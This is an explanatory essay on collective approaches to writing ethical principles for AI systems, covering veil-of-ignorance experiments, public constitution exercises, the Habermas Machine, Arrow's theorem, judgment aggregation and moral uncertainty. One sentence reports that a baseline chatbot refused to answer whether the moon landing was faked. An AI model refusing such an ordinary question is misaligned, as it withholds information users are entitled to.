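| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
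| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

The four principles were:

- Maximise the lowest income, which is how the experimenters presented Rawls's view. This selects distribution 4.
- Maximise the average income, which is how they presented Harsanyi's. This selects distribution 1.
- Maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum. With a minimum of $13,000, this selects distribution 3.
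- Maximise the average after limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. With a limit of $16,000, this selects distribution 2.

Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 reached agreement. The other seven were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters mistakenly made groups stop and vote after five minutes. Elsewhere, any member could keep the discussion going.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, including a few that did not need unanimity, 63 chose a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose to maximise the average income, and only one chose to maximise the lowest. The students wanted nobody to be destitute, but they also worried about incentives and about who would pay. One of them said, "These floor things don't come for nothing."

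This is quite strong evidence against Rawls's prediction, at least for students playing for small stakes. It is weaker evidence against Harsanyi's, because he wrote about wellbeing rather than income, and an extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If every doubling of income added the same amount of wellbeing, distribution 3 would have the highest average wellbeing in the table, and a group that set a minimum of $13,000 would choose it too.

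The Warsaw groups' failures suggest that time to talk helps people agree, though Warsaw differed from the other sites in many other ways. It is harder to tell how many students changed their minds, because someone who still prefers another principle can join a unanimous vote just to be able to leave, and the stakes were too small for most people to hold out for long.

The experimenters set most of the agenda by choosing and describing the four principles, although groups could add their own. Unusually, two groups in Maryland tied the third principle's minimum to the average income.

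The groups also agreed more about the principle than about how high the minimum should be. In North America, the average minimum was between about $10,300 and $11,300, depending on the university, while in Warsaw it was $19,733. In the practice problem, a minimum of $11,000 excludes none of the distributions, so it leads to distribution 1, the same result as having no minimum. A minimum of $15,000 leads to distribution 4, which is Rawls's choice. The Warsaw average excludes all four distributions. People who agree to set a minimum must still make the larger decision about its amount, just as people who accept Badger's first principle must still decide what "large-scale" means.

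### One person, two principles and an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested whether a choice made behind a veil lasts. In five online studies, 2,508 people played a game about harvesting trees. In most of the studies, participants believed the other three members of their group were human, but they were computer programs. Some fields had far more trees than others, and participants expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest.

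Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the fields that already had plenty. Some participants chose before they knew which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

In the second study, which had 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by about 2.6. The researchers then gave everyone a new field and asked them to choose again, knowing their position in it. They looked at people who had benefited from their first choice and would now lose by repeating it. Among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% of the people who had been behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the others. Among those who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible,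 29% of the people who had been behind the veil and 33% of the others kept theirs.

So people can stick with a choice they made behind the veil after it is lifted, which is encouraging for the builders. But the second choice was hypothetical, with no money at stake. Giving up imaginary trees is also much easier than giving up a rule your religion requires, so the devout woman might still change her mind.

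Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted that choice far better than their attitude to risk did. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the poorest players will naturally call that choice fair.

Wording also seems to have mattered. In the last study, the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and kept the bar charts that showed who would get what. The veil no longer had a statistically significant effect. That study had only 235 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the first study was about the same size and found a large one. Some participants may have been responding to the word "disadvantaged" as much as to the distribution of trees.

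Most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, whereas only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups chose to maximise the lowest income. The experiments differ in several ways, but the most obvious explanation is that Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a guaranteed minimum as an option. Participants who wanted one had to choose between two principles they might have rejected in a group with more options. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles in future. Their participants also chose alone, so nobody could propose a third option or object to the first two.

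In both experiments, everyone wanted more of the same thing, and the only question was how to share it. Neither covered anything like the dying man or the trolley. Badger's builders would have to use a veil for disputes in which people want different things, and these results give little evidence of how well that would work.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Some companies that make chatbots also use written principles. Constitutional AI is a training method in which one language model compares two possible responses and picks the one that fits a principle better. The system in training then learns from these choices. The AI company Anthropic had written the principles for its chatbot, Claude, itself. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to see what the public would write instead. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective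 Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI.
2. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with and took seven of them from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.
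3. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.
4. A program divided participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and kept the highest-scoring ones.
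5. The organisers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.
6. Anthropic trained a small model on it and compared this with a similar model trained on the company's constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. This is true for people with unusual views, but the scoring protected the smaller of the two groups quite well. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723, even though about 86% of all participants would have supported it. A minority scattered across both groups had no such protection. If 95% of each group supported a statement, it would score 0.90 however badly it treated the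 other 5%.

The organisers chose the cut-off to make the public constitution similar in length to Anthropic's, so that the training would work. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted public statements until they had the same number. The cut-off therefore does not reflect any view about how much agreement a principle needs.

That was one of many decisions the organisers made, along with choosing the population, the first statements and the rules for moderation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the exercise, they list these decisions and admit that reasonable people could disagree with them. For example, they removed a statement about keeping people with criminal records away from AI. This openness makes their decisions much easier to criticise, but Badger's builders would still need someone else to make such decisions, or at least to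 review them.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and concluded that there is common ground on how AI should behave. Some of the agreement was easy to get, because the 75 principles include choosing the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone would vote for a response with fewer good qualities, so two people could both accept the first of these principles even if they disagreed about everything else.

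The organisers' examples of statements that divided the two groups are more useful to Badger. Under one, the AI would put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. Under another, it would put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The organisers dropped both because neither had enough support in both groups. This disagreement is close to the question of whether Badger's first principle should rank above his second. The scoring therefore kept values that most people share but removed the dispute about how to rank them.

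Suppose a patient has decided against an operation that would probably save her life, and asks the chatbot to help her write to the surgeon. The public constitution contains a principle about respecting human autonomy, which favours helping her, and one about not allowing a human being to come to harm through inaction, which favours trying to change her mind. It doesn't rank the two, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that real trade-offs would need much more human input.

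The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than the other model and was about as capable. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

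The exercise also cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Participants read each other's statements and voted on them, but could not ask for reasons or respond to them, so by Habermas's standard they were filling in a survey that they had partly written. Huang and colleagues list discussion between participants as an improvement they would like to see.

### Starting from answers instead of rules

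OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise that began with people's judgments of particular chatbot responses and didn't require them to read any principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking.

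OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI asked a language model to rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time on average. If that figure counts pairs of responses, participants would have agreed with random rankings about half the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

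OpenAI then looked for changes to the document that would explain the disagreements. Sometimes a researcher proposed a change after reading the participants' comments, and sometimes a language model did. The company's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

Judging responses keeps people from merely agreeing on empty phrases, since they cannot rank four answers to a question about a conspiracy theory without deciding how blunt the chatbot should be. But it also makes it harder to establish whether they agree on principles. Two people may put the same answer first for different reasons, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether they accepted the rules it had inferred from their rankings. Agreement on verdicts did not establish agreement on rules in Anderson and Anderson's programs either, although their ethicists could at least read the rule.

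OpenAI also selected the requests, generated the responses and made the final decisions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls collective alignment a public feedback mechanism, which seems accurate. The company acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. It also says that no single default will satisfy everyone, and is considering several defaults for people with different values. Having several defaults might suit a company with many customers, but Badger wanted one program for everybody.

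In November 2025, a newer exercise by Stanford included the discussion that both companies had left out. It used a method called Deliberative Polling with 503 people from the United States and India. Outside organisations checked the participants' briefing materials for balance, and the participants questioned experts and talked in small groups online. Organisers of deliberative polls normally ask the same questions before and after the discussion to measure how far opinions move. The method is better suited to finding out what informed people think than to writing a constitution, because somebody else still chooses the questions and turns the answers into rules.

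Meanwhile, the companies' own documents have grown longer. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which is much fuller than the list of principles it replaced. In the constitution's section on ethics, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that uses judgement. This is closer to Aristotle's practical wisdom than to Badger's ranked list. It also makes public agreement on the text less informative, because two people could both want a wise chatbot but expect opposite advice from it for the patient who refuses an operation.

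Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, objects that a few private firms are writing the rules for a system through which citizens will read, deliberate and decide. The exercises of 2023 and 2025 weaken this objection a little, because they used votes and rankings from thousands of ordinary people. But in both, the company and its partners decided which public views would count and how to word them.

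### A machine that drafts the agreement

Researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to write statements that a group could agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the system, called the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question of British public policy. The system drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground, and the members ranked them. The members then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system used these to produce new drafts, which the members ranked a final time.

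The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the system's statements with ones written by a human mediator, they preferred the system's 56% of the time. They also rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, agreement among group members on the original question had risen by about eight percentage points on average. Results were similar in a representative sample of the British public.

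This is better evidence that people changed their minds than either company's exercise provides, because the researchers asked people about the issue itself before and after. But the effect was modest, and we can't tell from an average whether people moved because they heard a good reason or because they learned what most of the group thought. Someone might also prefer one of the four statements because it is the clearest, and still vote against what it recommends.

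Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution specialist at University College London, warned in The Guardian's report on the study that some minorities may be too small to influence the group's statement even though the result affects them most. She was also concerned that participants had no chance to explain their feelings and so develop empathy for people on the other side. The researchers found that successful statements took account of dissent while respecting the majority, which helps a lone dissenter in a group of five but not people with the most to lose who are outside the group.

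Garson's second point also applies to the machine's name. Habermas wanted people to give reasons to each other and answer the replies. In the experiments, participants wrote to a computer, which determined how their reasons were presented to everyone else. A believer who refuses transfusions would never hear from the nurse directly, and neither could ask the other a question. This arrangement prevents interruptions and shouting, and gives shy people as much space as confident ones. But it also gives a great deal of influence to whatever writes the drafts, because five people might accept any of a dozen statements but can only choose among the ones they see.

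A skilful drafter can also write a statement that everyone accepts because it doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose five villagers are arguing about whether Tom should report his brother for stealing grain. The system might propose that family loyalty and honesty towards the village both matter, and that Tom should look for a way to respect both. All five could sincerely approve, and the statement might even make them kinder to each other, but Tom still wouldn't know whether to report his brother.

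## Combining views that still differ

Some participants will still disagree when discussion ends, but they may not need to vote on everything. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a police robot that finds a child smoking in a no-smoking area. One person wants the robot to call the police about any illegal activity, and another wants it to call the parents when a child is involved. They agree that it should not do both. The paper's algorithm treats the narrower rule as an exception to the broader one, as lawyers often do with conflicting laws, so the robot calls the parents about children and the police about adults.

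This works when somebody has stated a rule too broadly, but not when two people want different things in exactly the same circumstances, as when one would call the police about every offence and the other would call the parents. It can't settle disputes about how to rank Badger's principles either, because autonomy cannot rank both above and below suffering. The obvious way to settle those is to vote.

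### Voting on the ranking

Suppose Clara, David and Esther rank Badger's three principles like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Respect autonomy | Minimise suffering | Promote autonomy |
| David | Minimise suffering | Promote autonomy | Respect autonomy |
| Esther | Promote autonomy | Respect autonomy | Minimise suffering |

Clara and Esther put respecting autonomy above minimising suffering. Clara and David put minimising suffering above promoting autonomy. David and Esther put promoting autonomy above respecting it. Every principle therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

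They could vote on two principles and then put the winner against the third, but whoever chooses the order would control the result. If they start with promoting autonomy against respecting it, promoting autonomy wins and then loses to minimising suffering. With minimising suffering at the top, the program recommends secretly killing the dying man in Badger's example. If they start with minimising suffering against promoting autonomy, minimising suffering wins and then loses to respecting autonomy, which protects him.

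Cycles like this may be uncommon. Three people can rank three principles in 216 combinations (6 × 6 × 6), only 12 of which produce a cycle, and real rankings are not random. The economist Duncan Black showed that an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if the options can be arranged along one line so that every voter prefers options nearer to their favourite. With three options, this means that there is at least one option nobody ranks last. In the table, each principle comes last for somebody, so no such arrangement is possible. Morreau (2025) makes this point about the same pattern in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If none of Badger's students ranked minimising suffering last, a majority vote in his class could have produced a tie but not a cycle.

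### What Arrow proved

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might have to meet:

- **Any views.** The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- **A ranking.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
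- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks one principle above another, so does the result.
- **No dictator.** No single person's preferences prevail whatever everyone else thinks.
- **Independence.** The order of two principles in the result depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition, as Clara, David and Esther found. The builders therefore have to decide which condition their rule may sometimes break, though not every vote will go wrong.

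They could drop the first condition and hope that people's views fit Black's pattern, but they cannot know this before they ask. They could relax the second by allowing ties that do not carry over, so that A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that any such rule that meets the other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. If the group is small, it is an oligarchy. If it includes everyone in a worldwide conversation, somebody will object to almost every ranking and nearly everything will tie.

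The economist Amartya Sen found that unanimity can conflict with personal freedom. In his example, a prude and a less inhibited man have one copy of an erotic novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Both therefore prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it. But if each man decides for himself what to read, the prude may leave the book alone and the other man may read it, which is the result they both like less.

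Badger's first principle protects choices of this kind when they matter enough to a person, so a program that follows it must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Badger could accept this quite easily, because on his view the program could ignore what each man wants the other to read.

Independence is probably the best condition to give up. One rule that breaks it gives each person's first choice two points, their second choice one and their third none. With Clara, David and Esther's rankings, the three principles would tie on three points each. But suppose that, in a group of five, three people have Clara's ranking and two have David's. Minimising suffering gets 7 points, respecting autonomy gets 6 and promoting autonomy gets 2. Without promoting autonomy on the list, respecting autonomy would beat minimising suffering by three votes to two. Adding promoting autonomy late, as Badger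 did, would therefore reverse the order of the other two, even though nobody in the group ranks it first.

The rule also rewards people for lying about their rankings. Suppose the two people who put minimising suffering first actually rank respecting autonomy second. If everyone votes honestly, respecting autonomy gets 8 points and minimising suffering gets 7, but those two can make minimising suffering win by pretending to rank respecting autonomy last. The builders can limit both problems by fixing the list before anyone votes and keeping the rankings secret, although whoever writes the list will still have some influence.

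Arrow's rules also use only the order in which people rank the options, so they ignore whether Clara barely prefers her first choice to her second while David cares intensely about his. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his theorem no longer applies if people can grade the options, for example as essential, important or optional. But a grade is useful only if Clara and David mean roughly the same thing by "essential".

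### Voting on reasons or on verdicts

Even if they agree on a principle, people may disagree about how it applies. Suppose a hospital panel accepts that euthanasia is permissible if the patient's suffering is hopeless and the patient cannot form a view about it, and not otherwise. Its three members answer as follows:

| | Is the suffering hopeless? | Is the patient unable to form a view? | Is euthanasia permissible? |
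|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David | Yes | No | No |
| Esther | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has applied the rule correctly, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and prove that it is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective answers if it accepts any consistent set of answers from the members, treats all members alike, and decides every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

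The panel can avoid the inconsistency by voting on only some of the questions. It will permit euthanasia if it votes on the two conditions and then applies the rule, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

Voting on the conditions suits Badger's project better because it gives the family a reason for the decision and uses the same rule in every case. But it can produce a decision that nobody supports. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts that a different one of these conditions is met, so all three oppose the purchase. But a majority accepts each condition, so voting on the conditions would commit them to buying the guard.

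Voting on each condition separately can also reward dishonesty. David thinks the patient's suffering is hopeless, but he opposes euthanasia because he thinks the patient can form a view. If he falsely answers that the suffering is not hopeless, that condition loses its majority and he gets the verdict he wants.

For euthanasia, there is a good case for voting on the verdict. If most members think a killing is permissible, most must also accept each condition, so a vote on the verdict never permits a killing that a vote on the conditions would forbid. Suppose both questions have right answers and each member independently gets each one right 80% of the time. If only one condition is met, voting on the conditions wrongly permits the killing about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the verdict. If both are met, voting on the conditions correctly permits it about 80% of the time,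 compared with 70%. The choice therefore depends on how much worse it is to kill somebody wrongly than to let hopeless suffering continue.

The builders need to choose a method for combining views before they hear any cases, or people will pick whichever method gives the verdict they prefer. They also cannot give the program the panel's majority answers on all three questions, because those answers contradict the rule.

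List and Pettit discuss other solutions. The panel could let its chair decide whenever the answers clash, but this would give one member more power than the others. It could also accept an answer only if a large enough majority supports it. With three linked questions, requiring more than two-thirds prevents contradictions, but a panel of three would then have to be unanimous, and this panel would have no collective answer to any of its questions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) gives a condition, similar to Black's, under which the dilemma cannot arise. The members must be able to stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yes answers are on one side and all the no answers on the other, which Clara, David and Esther cannot do.

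### Letting models of the voters decide

A program that answers millions of questions cannot convene a panel for each one. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed learning how people would vote and using those predictions in new cases. They tested the idea with about 18 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website. The method has four steps:

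1. Ask each person to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of people who die or whether they were crossing legally. An outcome's score for that person is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights.
3. Average everyone's weights, because a car whose brakes have failed has no time to consult over a million separate models.
4. In a new case, choose the outcome with the highest score on the average weights.

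Scores cannot form a cycle, because if A scores more than B and B scores more than C, A must score more than C. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, once the program has combined everyone's weights into this single model, most of the usual voting rules would select the same outcome. Using scores avoids Arrow's result because they contain more information than rankings, but it requires adding one person's weights to another's, which Arrow thought meaningless. In this model, people whose choices follow a clear pattern get larger weights than people who waver, so they influence the average more.

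In a test with 3,000 cases, the average model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how little averaging changes the result, not how accurate the individual models were, and the website supplied only about 14 choices per person. In a simulation with known preferences, models trained on 30 choices per person picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models trained on 100 choices did so 92.4% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people.

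Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its share of the population. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined a simplified population of two groups, with everyone in a group thinking alike. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow, a wider angle between the arrows means more disagreement. At 90 degrees, the groups disagree on half of all cases. If the minority is 30% of the population and everyone answers honestly, the model implies that the minority gets its way in about 26% of the disputed cases. At 150 degrees, the groups disagree on five cases in six, and the minority gets its way in only about 13% of them.

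People who know their answers will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate. If the minority overstates its views to pull the average towards them, the majority can always overstate its own enough to pull it back. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, they may never reach such a point.

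However, a united 70% would also win every time in an ordinary vote on each case, even if everyone were honest. Averaging treats the minority better than that when people are honest. The finding therefore counts only weakly against averaging in particular, because a majority can dominate under many rules. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* also considers using the median of each weight instead of the average, but then the majority wins every dispute even when both groups are honest.

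Another option is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying about their weights. But if the program drew a new person for each case, a hospital might have to refuse one family's request and grant an identical one the next day. If it drew only once, one person's values would decide every case.

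A more basic objection is that a popular answer may still be wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues turned to voting because ethicists have not agreed on principles, and they quote an argument that individual moral mistakes may be "washed out in the aggregate." Mistakes do cancel out when they point in different directions. If each of 1,001 people independently has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if each has only a 40% chance, because most people share a prejudice, the majority is almost certain to be wrong, and adding voters makes a wrong answer even more likely.

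Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether features such as gender and profession should determine who lives. If most of the website's users undervalue people who are overweight, the averaged weights will reflect that prejudice. The builders can remove that feature, but they would be overriding the vote because they think the prejudice is wrong. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) points out that the builders would also need to stop people from voting repeatedly.

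Noothigattu and colleagues suggest adding ethical and legal principles over time and using the learned vote only for cases these do not settle. This would suit Badger's machine quite well. His principles could rule out killing the dying man, however popular it was, and the vote could decide cases in which the principles tie.

### When one person is unsure

A single person can face the same cycle if they think Clara, David and Esther are equally likely to be right. Philosophers call being unsure which moral theory is true "moral uncertainty". *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a kind of voting in which the theories are the voters and each theory's weight is the person's credence in it, or how confident they are that it is right.

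Suppose you are wondering whether to tell a comforting lie. You have 60% credence in a theory that scores the lie +2 and 40% in one that scores it −10. Both score not lying at 0. If you follow the theory you find most likely, you should lie. But you could instead multiply each score by your credence and add the results:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.8

This is less than 0, so you should not lie. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill is the best-known defender of this method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. It seems sensible to take seriously a 40% chance of doing something gravely wrong, just as you might refuse food that was probably safe but could be poisoned.

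The −10 is hard to interpret because the two theories measure different things, and a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. If you divided the second theory's scores by five, the lie would score −2 on that scale and +0.4 overall, so telling it would be the right choice. The builders had the same problem with points for fidelity and benefit, but they could at least ask one person how much good would justify breaking a promise. Here the answer depends on the theory. Some theories also only rank actions, so they have no scores to convert.

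You could rescale each theory's scores so that its best and worst options are always one point apart. Lying would then score 0.6 and not lying 0.4. But with only two options, this method always favours the theory you find more likely, so it no longer matters that the lie is a serious wrong under one theory and a minor kindness under the other.

Large numbers cause another problem, fanaticism, in which a theory you hardly believe determines what you do. Szabo and colleagues imagine a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left-hand room because the robot can expect to save two people there. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory that requires it to rescue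 anyone it finds in immediate danger:

| | Utilitarian score (99%) | Deontological score (1%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right-hand room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory to which it assigns very little credence. Szabo and colleagues propose two methods that would send it left. The first ignores the most extreme scores for each option, up to a set share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. The second compares the options' median scores, weighting each theory by its credence.

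Using the median prevents fanaticism completely, but it ignores every other theory once one has more than half of your credence. In the case of the lie, it would recommend lying despite a 40% chance of serious wrongdoing. Ignoring the most extreme scores, up to 10% of credence, handles both cases better, since the robot goes left and you still don't lie. But a theory with 11% credence and enormous scores could still dominate, and one with 9% would be ignored whenever its scores were the most extreme.

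The robot's fanaticism also depends heavily on the choice of scale. If the deontological scores were −100 and −10 and nothing else changed, the left-hand room would score −1.99 and the right-hand room −2.08, so the robot would go left. Szabo and colleagues assumed that the theories already share a scale and chose the large numbers to represent the force of an obligation. A 1% chance of disaster can be a good reason to change your plans when you know how bad the disaster would be, but it is a much weaker reason when the only evidence of its size is a number that somebody picked.

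They also equate a theory's credence with how widely society supports it. The builders could then get the numbers from a survey, but a theory that 40% of people believe doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being true. If the builders substitute popularity for probability, the objection to voting applies here too.

### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested another approach in 2009, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how confident you are in it. The delegates debate what you should do, make deals and vote. 60 delegates would support the lie and 40 would oppose it.

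If the larger party could always win, it would have no reason to make deals. Bostrom therefore proposed that the delegates should bargain as if each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Suppose you face a second choice, about which the 60 care a great deal and the 40 care only a little:

| | What winning is worth to the 60 | What winning is worth to the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to lie | 2 | 10 |
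| The second choice | 10 | 2 |

Without a deal, the 60 expect to gain 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points on their own scale, and the 40 expect to gain 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 on theirs. If each side gives way on the choice it cares about less, each gains 10 points. Under that deal, you would not tell the lie, and the majority would get its way on the second choice.

Nobody has to convert one theory's scores into another's, because each theory's delegates only compare what they would gain with what they would give up. The parliament also limits fanaticism, because a theory with 1% credence has one delegate in a hundred, and multiplying all its scores by a thousand would not give it more votes.

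But if you have only one decision to make, the delegates have nothing to trade, and the answer depends on how the parliament settles a vote when bargaining fails. Some delegates may also refuse to bargain. Kant's delegates, for example, could hardly agree to a lie in one case in return for a kept promise in another. The delegates are also imaginary, so somebody has to work out what deals they would make, which would be an enormous job for a program covering every dilemma.

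Real participants could bargain in the same way. Clara might accept David's view about seat belts if he accepted hers about euthanasia, and both might be pleased with the result. But a patient whose life depends on the euthanasia verdict would have had no part in the deal, and could fairly object that David's feelings about seat belts are no reason for that verdict.

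## How much agreement is enough

A vote or a bargain can produce a list of principles even if the participants still disagree. The builders then have to decide whether to run the program or continue the discussion. Their decision depends on what they need people to agree about.

Suppose some doctors are discussing the dying man whose family want the hospital to give him a secret lethal injection. The doctors could aim for any of these, from the most agreement to the least:

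1. The same principles for the same reasons. They all rank Badger's principle about large-scale concepts of the good first, because they all think a life belongs to the person living it.
2. The same principles for different reasons. They all rank it first, but one is a Kantian who thinks nobody may treat a person as a mere means, one thinks people usually know best what will make them happy, and one believes that people must answer to God for their own choices.
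3. The same verdicts without shared principles. They all refuse to give the injection, but one objects to the deception, one to ignoring the man's wishes and one to killing of any kind.
4. Fair terms for living with different verdicts. They disagree about the injection but will all accept a court's ruling.

Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, expects ethics committees to rarely agree completely on both reasons and conclusions, because people send them contested questions and choose members with different outlooks. He thinks complete agreement is most likely when a question is so new that nobody has a firm view yet.

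Rawls called agreement on the same principles for different reasons an "overlapping consensus". He hoped religious and secular citizens could each support the same principles of justice on the basis of their own beliefs, and that this would last longer than a truce, which either side may break once it is strong enough to win. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a less demanding kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He thought judges with different theories could often settle a case on narrow grounds without agreeing on a theory. People can likewise agree to protect an endangered species even if some value nature, others want stable ecosystems and others hope for new medicines.

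A computer doesn't need to know why people accept its principles, but an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons, may not be enough because those reasons affect how they interpret a principle in a new case. Suppose two doctors agree that patients' choices should be respected, one because she trusts people to judge their own happiness and the other because he is a Kantian. A patient then refuses treatment, and good evidence shows that nearly everyone in his position is later glad to have had it. The first doctor may now want to override him, while the Kantian will not, so they would write different programs from the same principle.

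Agreement on verdicts helps even less with new cases. If the dying man learned the truth and asked for the injection himself, the doctors who objected to the deception and to ignoring his wishes would no longer object, but the doctor who opposes all killing would still refuse.

### Eleven commissioners and three words

In 1972, Americans learned that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress set up a national commission two years later to recommend rules for research on people and identify the ethical principles behind them.

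The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the commission, found that its eleven members usually agreed even on quite detailed recommendations, but that Catholics and humanists each justified them by their own beliefs. In a passage that Benjamin quotes, Toulmin wrote that "apparently, they could not agree why they agreed about it."

Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, recalled in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that the commissioners believed in principles but worked as casuists, comparing hard cases with clearer ones. He and Toulmin defended this method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising clear examples of things like cruelty and kindness, which even a small child can do.

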